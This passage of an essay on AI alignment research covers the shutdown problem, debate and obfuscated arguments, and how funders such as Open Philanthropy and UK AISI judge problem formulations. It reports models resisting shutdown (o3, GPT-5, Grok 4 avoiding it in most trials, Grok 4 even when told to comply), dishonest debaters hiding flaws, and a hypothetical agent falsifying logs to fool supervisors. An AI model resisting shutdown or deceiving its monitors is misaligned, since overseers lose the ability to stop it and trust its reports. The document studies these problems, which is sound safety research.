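Soares and colleagues prove that both failures occur in general when the payoff is too low or too high. An agent that seeks shutdown might do harm just to make the programmers press the button.

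A payoff of 10 works here, but only until something changes. If the agent won the lottery, its normal goal would suddenly be worth more than shutting down. Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had proposed a fix called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the payoff. For each action a, it adds this correction to the utility of shutting down:

f(a) = E[normal utility | not pressed, a] − E[shutdown utility | pressed, a]

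E means the expected value. With this correction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the odds. But it now values each action by the normal utility that action would bring if nobody pressed the button, so it plans as if nobody ever will.

Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so building the arm is worth 10. The agent therefore builds it, arranging its own shutdown after tails. If the room already had an arm that pressed the button after heads, leaving it would be worth 0 and removing it would be worth 5, so the agent would remove it.

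Utility indifference therefore fails the conditions about causing and preventing shutdown, although it was designed to meet them. It also fails the condition about other agents. For example, an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site would not make the slightest extra effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button, because it plans as if nobody will press it. The agent does shut down when someone presses the button, and it otherwise pursues its normal goal, at least in a loose sense.

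Soares and colleagues presented this as a toy model and didn't expect anyone to attach such a shutdown button to a real system. They also pointed out that nobody had defined safe shutdown. A crane that stops at once, for example, could endanger people nearby. They left the problem "wide-open" and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

### The AI Alignment Awards

A 2022 contest invited entries on the shutdown problem and on a second problem, about AI systems that learn unintended goals. Open Philanthropy granted $75,000 for the shutdown contest. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022) listed prizes of up to $100,000, though the organisers expected to pay most winners between $1,000 and $20,000. They mainly wanted entries from people who had never done alignment research, and asked for only 500 words.

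ARC had given ELK entrants a list of counterexamples to defeat. The Alignment Awards had no such test, and entrants could win by defining the shutdown problem more rigorously, finding new difficulties or suggesting new ways to think about it. A commenter quoted scoring rules that gave half the marks for explaining how a proposal helped, a quarter for understanding a core problem and a quarter for admitting limitations. The organisers said these rules came from an old version, but added that the problems were not yet defined well enough for precise criteria.

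The four named judges, who included Soares, therefore had wide discretion. One critic counted only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference among the four, and thought established researchers would find the panel strange. The organisers replied that they had chosen people who had thought hard about these two problems. Both points are fair, because when a problem has no agreed test, outsiders have to trust the judges, and the people who know the problem best may have few credentials that outsiders recognise.

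The two contests received 118 entries and awarded seven main prizes, four of them for the shutdown problem (*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023)). The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the largest, $16,000, for two theorems and a proposed solution. Soares called Thornley's entry "a great start" but wanted it to be shorter and to examine more deeply what happens when an agent violates the usual axioms of rational choice.

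Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two attractive conditions conflict. One is that if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with more expected utility. The other is that the agent should prefer an action that turns out better both if it is shut down and if it isn't. Four actions are enough to produce a contradiction:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
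|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The agent should prefer A to B because shutdown is equally likely in both and A has more expected utility. It should prefer B to C because B is better whether or not shutdown occurs. For the same two reasons, it should prefer C to D and D to A, which makes its preferences circular. Utility indifference avoids this cycle by using only the utility without shutdown, which ranks B above A. Soares expected the result to be useful for analysing proposals, since each must give up one of the two conditions.

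The other two winning entries received $6,000 each. Elliot Nelson proposed making shutdown valuable to the agent by correcting its beliefs while it is off and then restarting it. Richard Ngo, another judge, said this would probably require a way to elicit or interpret the model's latent beliefs, so the proposal depends on something like ELK. In the other entry, Ethan Perez and three colleagues used language models to write tests of other language models and found, among other things, that training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown. This finding is useful evidence about the worry, but it doesn't address the five conditions.

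People disagreed about whether the problem was still open. A commenter on the contest announcement, who had written several papers on corrigibility, considered the technical side mostly solved and thought the hard part was forcing companies to use the solutions. The commenter listed papers with mathematical proofs, some of which extend Armstrong's indifference methods. Such papers usually formalise corrigibility, or one component of it, and then construct an agent with that property. Whether they solve the shutdown problem depends on which properties someone thinks a solution needs, and the 2015 list was only a minimum.

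### Thornley's version

Thornley shortened the list to three conditions: the agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. He dropped the condition about building other agents, though he argues in his contest entry that people could train for it separately.

Thornley developed the theorems in a 2024 philosophy paper, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley assumes, for example, that the agent's preferences don't go round in circles, that it prefers a higher chance of a better result, and that it plans by predicting its own later choices, but he doesn't assume that it maximises expected utility. He also assumes that it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. The first theorem is that,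 under these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects after one, and will reliably cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

A useful agent cares about many differences between outcomes, so it will usually have one of these preferences. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper about interrupting AI agents, notes that patience, like other useful qualities, can strengthen the incentive to manipulate the button.

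Thornley uses the theorems to decide which assumption to give up, and chooses completeness. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People often have incomplete preferences. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music will probably still be undecided if the law firm offers another $100 a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would have made them prefer law.

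Thornley proposes giving an agent this kind of gap between any two futures in which it shuts down at different times. The agent can still prefer five coins to three when the shutdown time is the same, which makes it useful. But it has no preference between shutting down now with three coins and shutting down later with fifty. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* argues that such an agent plausibly won't spend resources on changing when it shuts down. Extending the proposal from outcomes that are certain to gambles takes further principles, which Thornley's entry also describes.

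### Training agents not to care how long they run

The proposed training puts an agent in the same situation many times and reduces its reward when it keeps choosing the same running time. The agent does best by varying how long it runs and performing well each time. Thornley et al. (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to do this in gridworlds, which are small board-like games. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger neural networks and language models.

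Two scores, neutrality and usefulness, measure success. Neutrality is highest when the agent chooses every available length equally often. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in the time it chose. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps and collect two coins in total. If it chooses each length half the time and collects as many coins as it can, its usefulness is (0.5 × 1/1) + (0.5 × 2/2) = 1, the maximum. But it collects 1.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent would always take the extra time and collect 2.

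Thorstad objects that this loss can grow without limit. With 100 coins available in the longer game, the neutral agent would average 50.5. It can't lose more than half of the coins it could have collected when there are only two lengths, but it could lose a much larger share with many lengths. Cullen and colleagues know that their score differs from everyday usefulness. The loss matters because people want AI agents to finish long projects, and an agent that doesn't care how long it runs may need some other reason to carry on.

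The trained agents still did well on the researchers' own measure. In situations they had not met in training, the game-playing agents were 11% or 17% more useful than agents with ordinary training, depending on the algorithm. The language models also learned to be neutral and useful in new situations. However, an October 2026 update to the online summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that some earlier language-model results had partly depended on the order of the options. A model can therefore appear not to care about length for reasons unrelated to its preferences. The researchers repeated the experiments with bigger models and a random order.

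### Theorems about the button and worries about catastrophe

Thorstad accepts Thornley's theorem but denies that it supports the larger worry that people couldn't stop an AI system about to cause a catastrophe. The theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told. An AI agent might likewise take a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. If it cares about what people want, it will also see ignoring the request as bad in itself, which contradicts Thornley's assumption that it doesn't mind interfering with the shutdown button.

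Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike interfering. Thorstad answers that this training would be needed only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore people's objections, which the theorem doesn't establish. He is right, but the theorem can still show designers which assumptions a safe agent has to break, as Thornley intended. An agent that respects requests would break one of them.

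Experiments have not settled the dispute either. In a study Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When told to allow it, o3 still avoided shutdown 2% of the time, GPT-5 0% and Grok 4 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the behaviour therefore looks like confusion about conflicting instructions, but the designers of a safe agent would not want its obedience to depend on such careful wording.

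Other researchers have kept changing the conditions. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, drop the ban on seeking shutdown and propose an AI whose goal is to be switched off, so that it would shut down if it escaped human control. Thorstad drops the ban too, because he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages people to stop it from causing a disaster. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, keep the ban and treat the problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person. In *Human Control* (2023), an agent solves a shutdown problem if the person's expected utility is at least zero. Ryan Carey, who presented that paper, wrote in a comment on Akash's announcement of the contest results (2023) that corrigibility isn't quite what a safety guarantee needs.

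### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

The obfuscated arguments problem came out of an experiment on debate, a proposed way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue, a human judge decides who won, and the winner is rewarded. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole argument, because the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement. For example, one AI writes a large change to a computer program, and another says that a particular function gives the wrong result. They trace the dispute to a library, and then to which version of it is installed, which the judge can look up.

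In a 2018 paper, Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a judge with limited computing power could use debate to settle extremely hard problems. Their proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, often on physics questions, and fixed several problems as they went. For instance, when dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous wording, Barnes and Christiano let the opponent question a copy of the debater that knew nothing of the debate after the ambiguous statement.

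Researchers found no fix for one tactic in debate. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that contained a mistake without knowing where it was. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but couldn't find the mistake either. To build such an argument, a debater keeps adding claims that sound reasonable and would probably be true if the conclusion were true, but have about a 50% chance of being true if it is false. After enough of these, an argument for a false conclusion almost certainly contains several false claims that nobody has identified.

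Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick some number X and claim that no such factor is below X and none is above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to reject this argument. The physics arguments were harder to reject because they looked just like honest ones.

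An honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters. The dishonest debater can then say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, and the judge hears the same exchange as before with the roles reversed. Checking a few steps rarely helps, since nearly all the steps of a dishonest argument are correct too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust only arguments small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to hold despite a few. They wanted a method for learning anything a model knows, which was also the aim of the ELK report that Christiano co-wrote a year later.

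### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. Irving did this work at AISI, which also publishes debate-related problems for other researchers.

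Suppose Alice's false conclusion depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older kind of debate, an opponent who guesses has a 10% chance of choosing the false subclaim and a 0.1% chance of choosing correctly three rounds in a row. Bob can instead say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with his view that the conclusion is false, and it gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true.

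Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob is. If she picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets (0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0. Saying "too high" works no better. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

But Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose she gives a correct proof with 40 steps. Bob can falsely claim that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 1/40 chance of being the wrong one. Alice knows every step is right, but whichever one she picks, Bob's estimate is off by only 2.5 percentage points, so his penalty for lying is very small.

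The protocol therefore needs stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The 40-step proof has a ρ of 40. Now suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most studies support it. To deny this, Bob has to say that at least ten of the 40 are mistaken, so he must give them an average chance of at least 25% of being wrong. Alice can win a much larger reward here by picking a sound study, and ρ is only 4.

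The main theorem has two parts. If Alice has a stable argument and can correctly answer every question in it, she can guarantee herself a certain minimum reward by being honest. If she is usually dishonest, some version of Bob can keep her average reward well below that minimum without using vastly more computation than she does, even if her arguments are unstable. Alice also loses if she is honest but her argument is unstable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safe way to fail.

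The theorem has needed one correction. An early version defined stability using the wrong kind of probability, which made the main result incorrect. Three complexity theorists found and fixed the error, then joined the paper as authors for its July 2026 revision. The same mistake could have gone unnoticed for much longer in a loosely worded argument.

### What the protocol leaves open

Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. Prover–estimator debate instead rejects both kinds when they are unstable, so dishonest debaters gain nothing, but people also lose many correct answers. This is progress because the danger was that people would believe false conclusions. How much it helps depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most fuzzy empirical questions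 have them, and suggest checking mathematical proofs by computer rather than by debate.

One way to make an argument stable is to support each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence, but the judge may be unable to tell whether they are independent. For example, ten articles that repeat one press release look like ten sources. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had listed this difficulty as an open problem. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post by someone who doesn't work on debate, tries to formalise it.

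Another concern is how much computation Bob needs. The upper bound includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. Bob may need less than the bound, but the protocol helps most when ρ is much smaller than q, which requires many subclaims. The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the right answers, so in practice training would have to produce him some other way.

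In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with small language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about long passages of text. The training didn't work. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover hardly changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou say the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they say their results don't refute the theory.

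Even a working protocol would be only one part of a safety argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists several requirements, including avoiding obfuscated arguments and having good enough human judgements at the end of the debate.

### How the outcomes compare

| | Shutdown problem | Obfuscated arguments | ELK |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it began | Conditions for an imagined agent | A failure in debates between people | A story, with a rule for rejecting strategies |
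| Who took it up | Mostly philosophers and decision theorists, some through a contest | Mostly complexity theorists | Contest entrants, ARC and experimenters |
| Was it revised? | Yes, repeatedly, with conditions dropped or replaced | Yes, into a theorem that requires stable arguments | ARC moved on to related problems |
| Best result so far | Theorems, and a training method tested on small tasks | A protocol with a proof but no successful training | Partial methods for cases with known answers |
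| Has it settled the worry? | No. Critics dispute both the danger and the cost of the fix | No. It rejects correct but unstable arguments | No |

The list of conditions made the shutdown problem easy to start working on. A philosopher could study it without training a model, and Snyder could show that two reasonable demands conflict. But the list also made it easy to drop conditions, and several people dropped ones they disliked. After eleven years, researchers still disagree about whether an agent may seek its own shutdown, so a solution to one version can count as a failure under another.

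The observed failure in debate gave researchers less freedom, because anyone who claims to have fixed it can be asked how the fix handles the iceberg and train-track arguments that defeated the honest debaters in 2020. People who could find an error in a proof took up the problem without a contest to recruit them, probably in part because it was close to questions that complexity theorists already knew how to ask. The advantage will be wasted, though, if researchers only prove theorems and never return to debates like the ones that exposed the problem.

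These three histories are weak evidence of how often precise problem statements succeed. The problems are well known because people kept working on them, while a problem that nobody took up leaves no later papers to compare. They also had prominent authors, and Christiano worked on two of the three, so some of the attention may have come from the authors' reputations rather than the quality of the problem statements. A fairer test would trace what happened to every open problem in several old research agendas, including those that nobody has mentioned since.

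## How do funders judge problem formulations?

Funders usually have to judge a problem statement years before anyone can see what came of it. They do most of this judging in private, and none appears to have published how it scored a particular problem statement. The best public evidence is indirect: a grant-maker's essay about the ELK contest, a set of reviews of theoretical papers, and the rules of a government research fund.

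### A grant-maker tries the ELK contest

Holden Karnofsky was helping to lead Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, when he wrote *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. He thought a lot of money and talent was available to reduce the risk from AI. But people knew so little about how hard alignment would be, or what well-scoped research could help, that a funder could rarely achieve much just by funding work. He hoped that theoretical work like ARC's would remove this bottleneck.

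He also liked how contained the contest was. An entrant had to make only one move in the builder–breaker game, had several earlier moves to copy, and could ask ARC naive questions. The field was too young to have a large body of research to read first.

Karnofsky's main worry about alignment theory was that researchers have no natural way to tell whether an insight matters. They could easily spend years making "fake progress" by writing down ideas that only seem important. He thought ARC's worst-case standard was a partial remedy because it lets ARC reject bad ideas quickly. The standard guards against fake progress on ELK, but it can't show that ELK is the right problem. Karnofsky wrote that it wasn't clear how relevant the issue would be in practice.

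He assessed the work by trying it, which he compared to visiting a charity before deciding whether to recommend it: helpful but not decisive. He spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest and found no solutions that excited him, but he understood the write-up well enough to "nitpick" it. His questions about a draft had already shown that it left a step unexplained. It assumed readers would see that if a video can fool a person, then a person who has the best possible AI help and also reviews the AI's actions can still be fooled. ARC added an explanation. Even after this help, he described ELK to his readers as "a pretty vaguely defined problem".

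Other people in the discussion gave estimates that a funder could use to judge how hard it is to start working on a problem. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, guessed that with the finished report she would have needed about 20 hours to have a 50% chance of winning a $5,000 prize. An ARC researcher said that someone with a technical degree but no background in alignment would be a pretty good fit for the field if they produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours. Both estimates are for a single contribution, so a funder can't infer much from them about how long a solution would take.

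The essay is not an independent assessment. Karnofsky sat on ARC's board, which he disclosed in a footnote, and Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky also cited his high opinion of ARC's researchers as one reason for his interest, and he wrote the essay to persuade people to enter a contest, not to justify a grant.

Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022, soon after the contest closed, and $1.25 million that November. It explained the larger grant in two short paragraphs, which described the money as general support for research on alignment techniques that could work in existing systems and scale up to future ones, and did not mention ELK. The ELK report was ARC's best-known work and probably helped, but that is a guess.

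### The 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy had explained its reasoning much more fully in 2016, when it considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI was working on mathematical theories of good reasoning and decision-making, including how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has time to check. The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π either is 7 or isn't, so classical probability theory assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to its being 7. But a sensible reasoner who can't calculate the digit would say about 1/10.

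Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, and recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review those that had been written up. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI's agenda might matter. The advisers and staff then met for a day to discuss it. All four advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that year, so they already had views about which problems deserved attention.

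The outsiders and the advisers had different jobs. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an email from the funder's lead investigator, Nick Beckstead, setting out the division. Outsiders would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to obtain, and how much they improved understanding of reasoning with limited computation. Only the advisers would judge whether more results like these would reduce the risk from AI. This division was sensible because a logician can judge whether a theorem is difficult without having any view on AI.

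Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the completed forms. Advisers judged whether each paper dealt with a real obstacle to safe AI and then, assuming it did, how far the paper addressed it. The two answers could differ. One paper showed how a theorem-proving program could reason about its own proofs. An outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. An adviser thought the paper seemed the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual for safety because they doubted that future AI systems would reason mainly by proving theorems.

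Reviewers also asked whether MIRI had chosen the right definitions. "Inductive Coherence" defined one standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and gave an algorithm that meets it. An outside reviewer couldn't see why its properties were the "right" ones. An adviser pointed out that a system could meet the standard and still be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. But a system that missed some patterns could be safe if it was suitably unsure about them. Solving the problem as written could therefore leave concerns about overconfident AI systems unresolved.

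Soares replied that MIRI was using simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, and was not aiming for perfection. He added that MIRI usually chose research directions by looking for things that nobody knew how to do even in principle, rather than by working backwards from imagined disasters. Much good mathematics has started that way, but it leaves a funder with no imagined disaster to compare the formulation with. Soares acknowledged that the choice rested on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to convey to the funder.

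### What the verdict paid for

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the funder might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. The advisers' discussion suggested that the reviewed work was roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of a larger grant.

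Some of the reasons for giving MIRI any money had nothing to do with its papers. Few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with "publicizing and sharpening" the value alignment problem, which MIRI had written about in depth as early as 2001. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should receive some support in recognition of that work. This is the clearest documented case of a funder paying for the formulation of a problem, but the grant came 15 years after that early writing, and nobody said how much of the $500,000 was for it.

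Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that Open Philanthropy look at how well the work posed problems. In an email that Soares excerpts, he wrote that most of the benefit came from "posing understandable problems crisply enough" for others to notice that nobody has solved them. His example was utility indifference, an attempted fix for the shutdown problem. It failed, but people who knew why were less likely to repeat the mistake. The questions on the review forms were mostly about results. The closest to Yudkowsky's point was whether other people could understand a paper and build on it, and one of the two outside reviewers of the inductive coherence paper left that question blank.

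It is also unclear how much the reviews could show. Soares had predicted a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would rate that paper "meh", with 20% each for "good" and "bad". MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the lukewarm reviews were almost no evidence either way. Open Philanthropy reported this prediction but saw no compelling alternative. The outsiders were more useful on questions with definite answers. One found gaps in the main proof of another paper, and MIRI then published clarifications. Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called that result incorrect. After the grant, MIRI (2016) suggested that its exposition might be weak or that the importance of its results might be inherently hard to assess from the papers alone.

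A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It had made more grants in the area and worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly, and one machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very positively. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance. At the time of the 2016 review, MIRI had presented the logical induction result but not yet written it up. Soares says that two of the papers that had failed to impress reviewers led to that result.

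Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, partly because one reader was enthusiastic about MIRI's work. That seems defensible as a bet on unusual research, since Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with similar credentials who was so enthusiastic. But the reader was judging a worked-out theory with theorems, and a problem submitted on its own would give such a reader much less to admire.

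### A funder that publishes the problems

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published problems and then invited people to work on them, reversing the usual order. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. *Our priority research areas* sorts the questions by academic discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. AISI warns applicants that a more detailed section isn't necessarily more important, because much of the difference in detail reflects what AISI and its collaborators have worked on.

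In a theoretical problem called "Bounded Rationality", UK AISI says it wants to "predict how powerful AI systems will behave in a range of scenarios". Researchers can already extrapolate from current models. They can also calculate the best strategies for agents with limited computing power, or for agents with unlimited computing power using Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. AISI asks whether there are other approaches. The question has a setting and an obvious reason to care, but it doesn't specify how accurate a prediction has to be or which scenarios count, so it's unclear when the research would be finished.

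AISI states more exactly what it would gain from solving the obfuscated arguments problem. According to *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, a solution would usually allow a guarantee that a trained system succeeds at a rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerated failure rate. It also explains that a capable system might still be able to choose where to fail. Suppose ε is 0.1% and the system answers a million questions, getting about 1,000 wrong. If the mistakes fall at random, most may be harmless, but a system that could choose might make all 1,000 on the questions that matter most. A funder can use this to work out what else it would have to pay for.

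AISI assessed applications against five criteria, which UK AISI's *How to apply* lists:

- **Relevant:** the proposal fits the project's aims, and its problem statement is well defined.
- **Feasible:** the objectives and methods are clear, and the plan is realistic for the time and budget.
- **Innovative:** the work goes beyond incremental improvements.
- **Actionable:** it has clear, tangible outputs and a path to being used.
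- **Likely to deliver:** the team has the expertise, and the budget is reasonable.

The application form also has a "Problem Statement" section of up to 500 words. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* suggests that applicants use it to explain what problem they want to solve, why it is important, how they would solve it and what is new, which makes it a summary of the whole project. Applicants whose intended output is a problem they can't solve would find it hard to explain how they would solve it.

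AISI's payment terms could also be awkward for this kind of work. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears and requires reports on milestones. ARC discarded several versions of its no-coincidence conjecture before settling on one, and a grantee doing similar work might produce only failed formulations for months. The rules don't exclude such work, but the applicant would have to persuade AISI to count a well-explained failure as a milestone.

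AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60, or about 7%, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The original timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, which would leave little time to examine definitions. Shortlisted applicants then worked with AISI staff on their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the applications. Each funder in the coalition could apply its own criteria. None of the three winning projects that AISI describes at length has a problem statement as its main output. They concern a safer AI design, economic theories of incentives and information, and more predictable training.

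That announcement, from February 2026, lists £27 million as the total funding available, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists over £27 million as the amount awarded in the first round, which would make the average grant about £450,000. AISI had promised to open a second round in the summer. By August it was telling applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants.

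### What funders ask least often

None of these funders groups its questions under "faithful", "tractable" and "important", so matching the questions to those tests takes some interpretation. The table includes two prize contests because prizes also fund this work.

| Who asked | Question | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Can a newcomer make a useful move? | Tractable |
| Karnofsky | Would progress show funders where else to spend? | Important |
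| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Is the result new, and how hard was it to get? | None. This measures the quality of the work |
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Is the obstacle real? | Important |
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | If it is, how far does the paper address it? | Faithful |
| AISI | Is the proposal relevant? | Important, but judged largely against AISI's own priorities |
| AISI | Is it feasible, and can this team do it? | Tractable |
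| AISI | Is it innovative? | None |
| AISI | Is it actionable? | Important |
| ARC's ELK contest | Does a strategy survive the known counterexamples? | None. ARC had already chosen the problem |
| AI Alignment Awards, in an early version of the rules | Does the entry explain how it would help? | Important |
| AI Alignment Awards, in an early version of the rules | Does the entrant understand a core problem? | Faithful, loosely |

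Funders give faithfulness the least attention. Open Philanthropy came closest to testing it, but had to rely on advisers who already knew the field. Half of the test is asking what people would learn from a proof that the problem has no solution, and no question in the table covers this.

This is probably because faithfulness is hard to check. A reviewer can get a rough sense of importance from the topic, and of tractability from the plan and the team. To judge faithfulness, a reviewer has to read the definitions and look for ways to satisfy them without solving the intended problem. A funder that writes its own list of problems also has little reason to ask applicants whether the list is right.

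The omission may do little harm in an ordinary research project, because researchers can correct a bad definition when it gets in their way. But when the definition is the project's output, other people will build on it, and they may not know which choices were arbitrary.

### Assessing an invented proposal

Suppose two researchers ask for £150,000 to spend a year writing a precise problem statement about summaries. AI agents now work for hours at a time and leave logs that no supervisor has time to read, so another model summarises each log. The researchers worry that every sentence in a summary could be true while the summary leaves out the one action that would have made the supervisor stop the agent. Their draft reads:

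> Given a log of up to 10,000 entries, write a summary of at most 200 words. In at least 98% of cases, a supervisor who reads only the summary must make the same continue-or-stop decision as one who reads the whole log.

The funder should first look for a useless solution that would pass the applicants' test. If one log in 100 contains a reason to stop the agent, a program that always writes "Nothing unusual happened" will lead to the right decision 99% of the time. The applicants could fix this by requiring supervisors to stop at least 95% of the agents they should stop and no more than 5% of the others. In 10,000 logs, supervisors would then catch at least 95 of the 100 bad agents but might also stop up to 495 harmless ones. The applicants should check whether real supervisors would tolerate about five false alarms for every true one.

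Next, the funder can imagine that somebody has solved the repaired problem. If an agent deletes the backups and its log records this, the summary should mention it. But if the agent writes a false entry in the log, the supervisor who reads everything is fooled as well, and the summary can include the false entry without penalty. The applicants may reasonably leave false logs to other researchers, but they have to say so and explain why omissions are worth studying separately.

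Applicants should also say what an impossibility proof would mean. For example, it is easy to prove that no 200-word summary could serve every conceivable supervisor. If each of the 10,000 entries might matter to somebody, the summary has to convey 10,000 separate yes-or-no facts, but even with a vocabulary of over 30,000 words, 200 words can convey only about 3,000. Real supervisors object to much the same things, so this proof would be no reason to worry, and the funder shouldn't pay for it.

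To test whether the draft is crisp, the funder could request a dozen possible answers, some of them deliberately bad, and have two outsiders independently mark each one pass or fail. If they agree on 11, the wording is probably clear enough, but agreement on seven is little better than chance. The funder should also ask for the versions the applicants have already rejected, with reasons, and could have a strong AI model spend a day searching for further lazy solutions. Evidence of tractability might be a partial result for very short logs, or a week's attempt by someone who didn't help write the draft.

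To show that the problem is important, the applicants could name a team that supervises agents and would change its practice if it had an answer. They should also compare their idea with the obvious alternative of having a second model read the whole log and flag anything suspicious. The problem matters much less if that works well enough, but it remains if nobody can trust the second model to flag everything.

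£150,000 is too much for the draft alone, since nobody outside the team has tried the problem. But the worry is specific and the first flaw is easy to repair, so about £20,000 for two or three months would be reasonable. These amounts are a judgement and don't come from any funder's rules. At the end, the applicants would deliver a revised statement, a decision about false logs, and the outsiders' marks.

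A large grant would make sense if the outsiders mostly agreed and somebody with no stake in the proposal had started work on the problem. Most of that money should go to people trying to solve the problem, since the authors would have less left to do.

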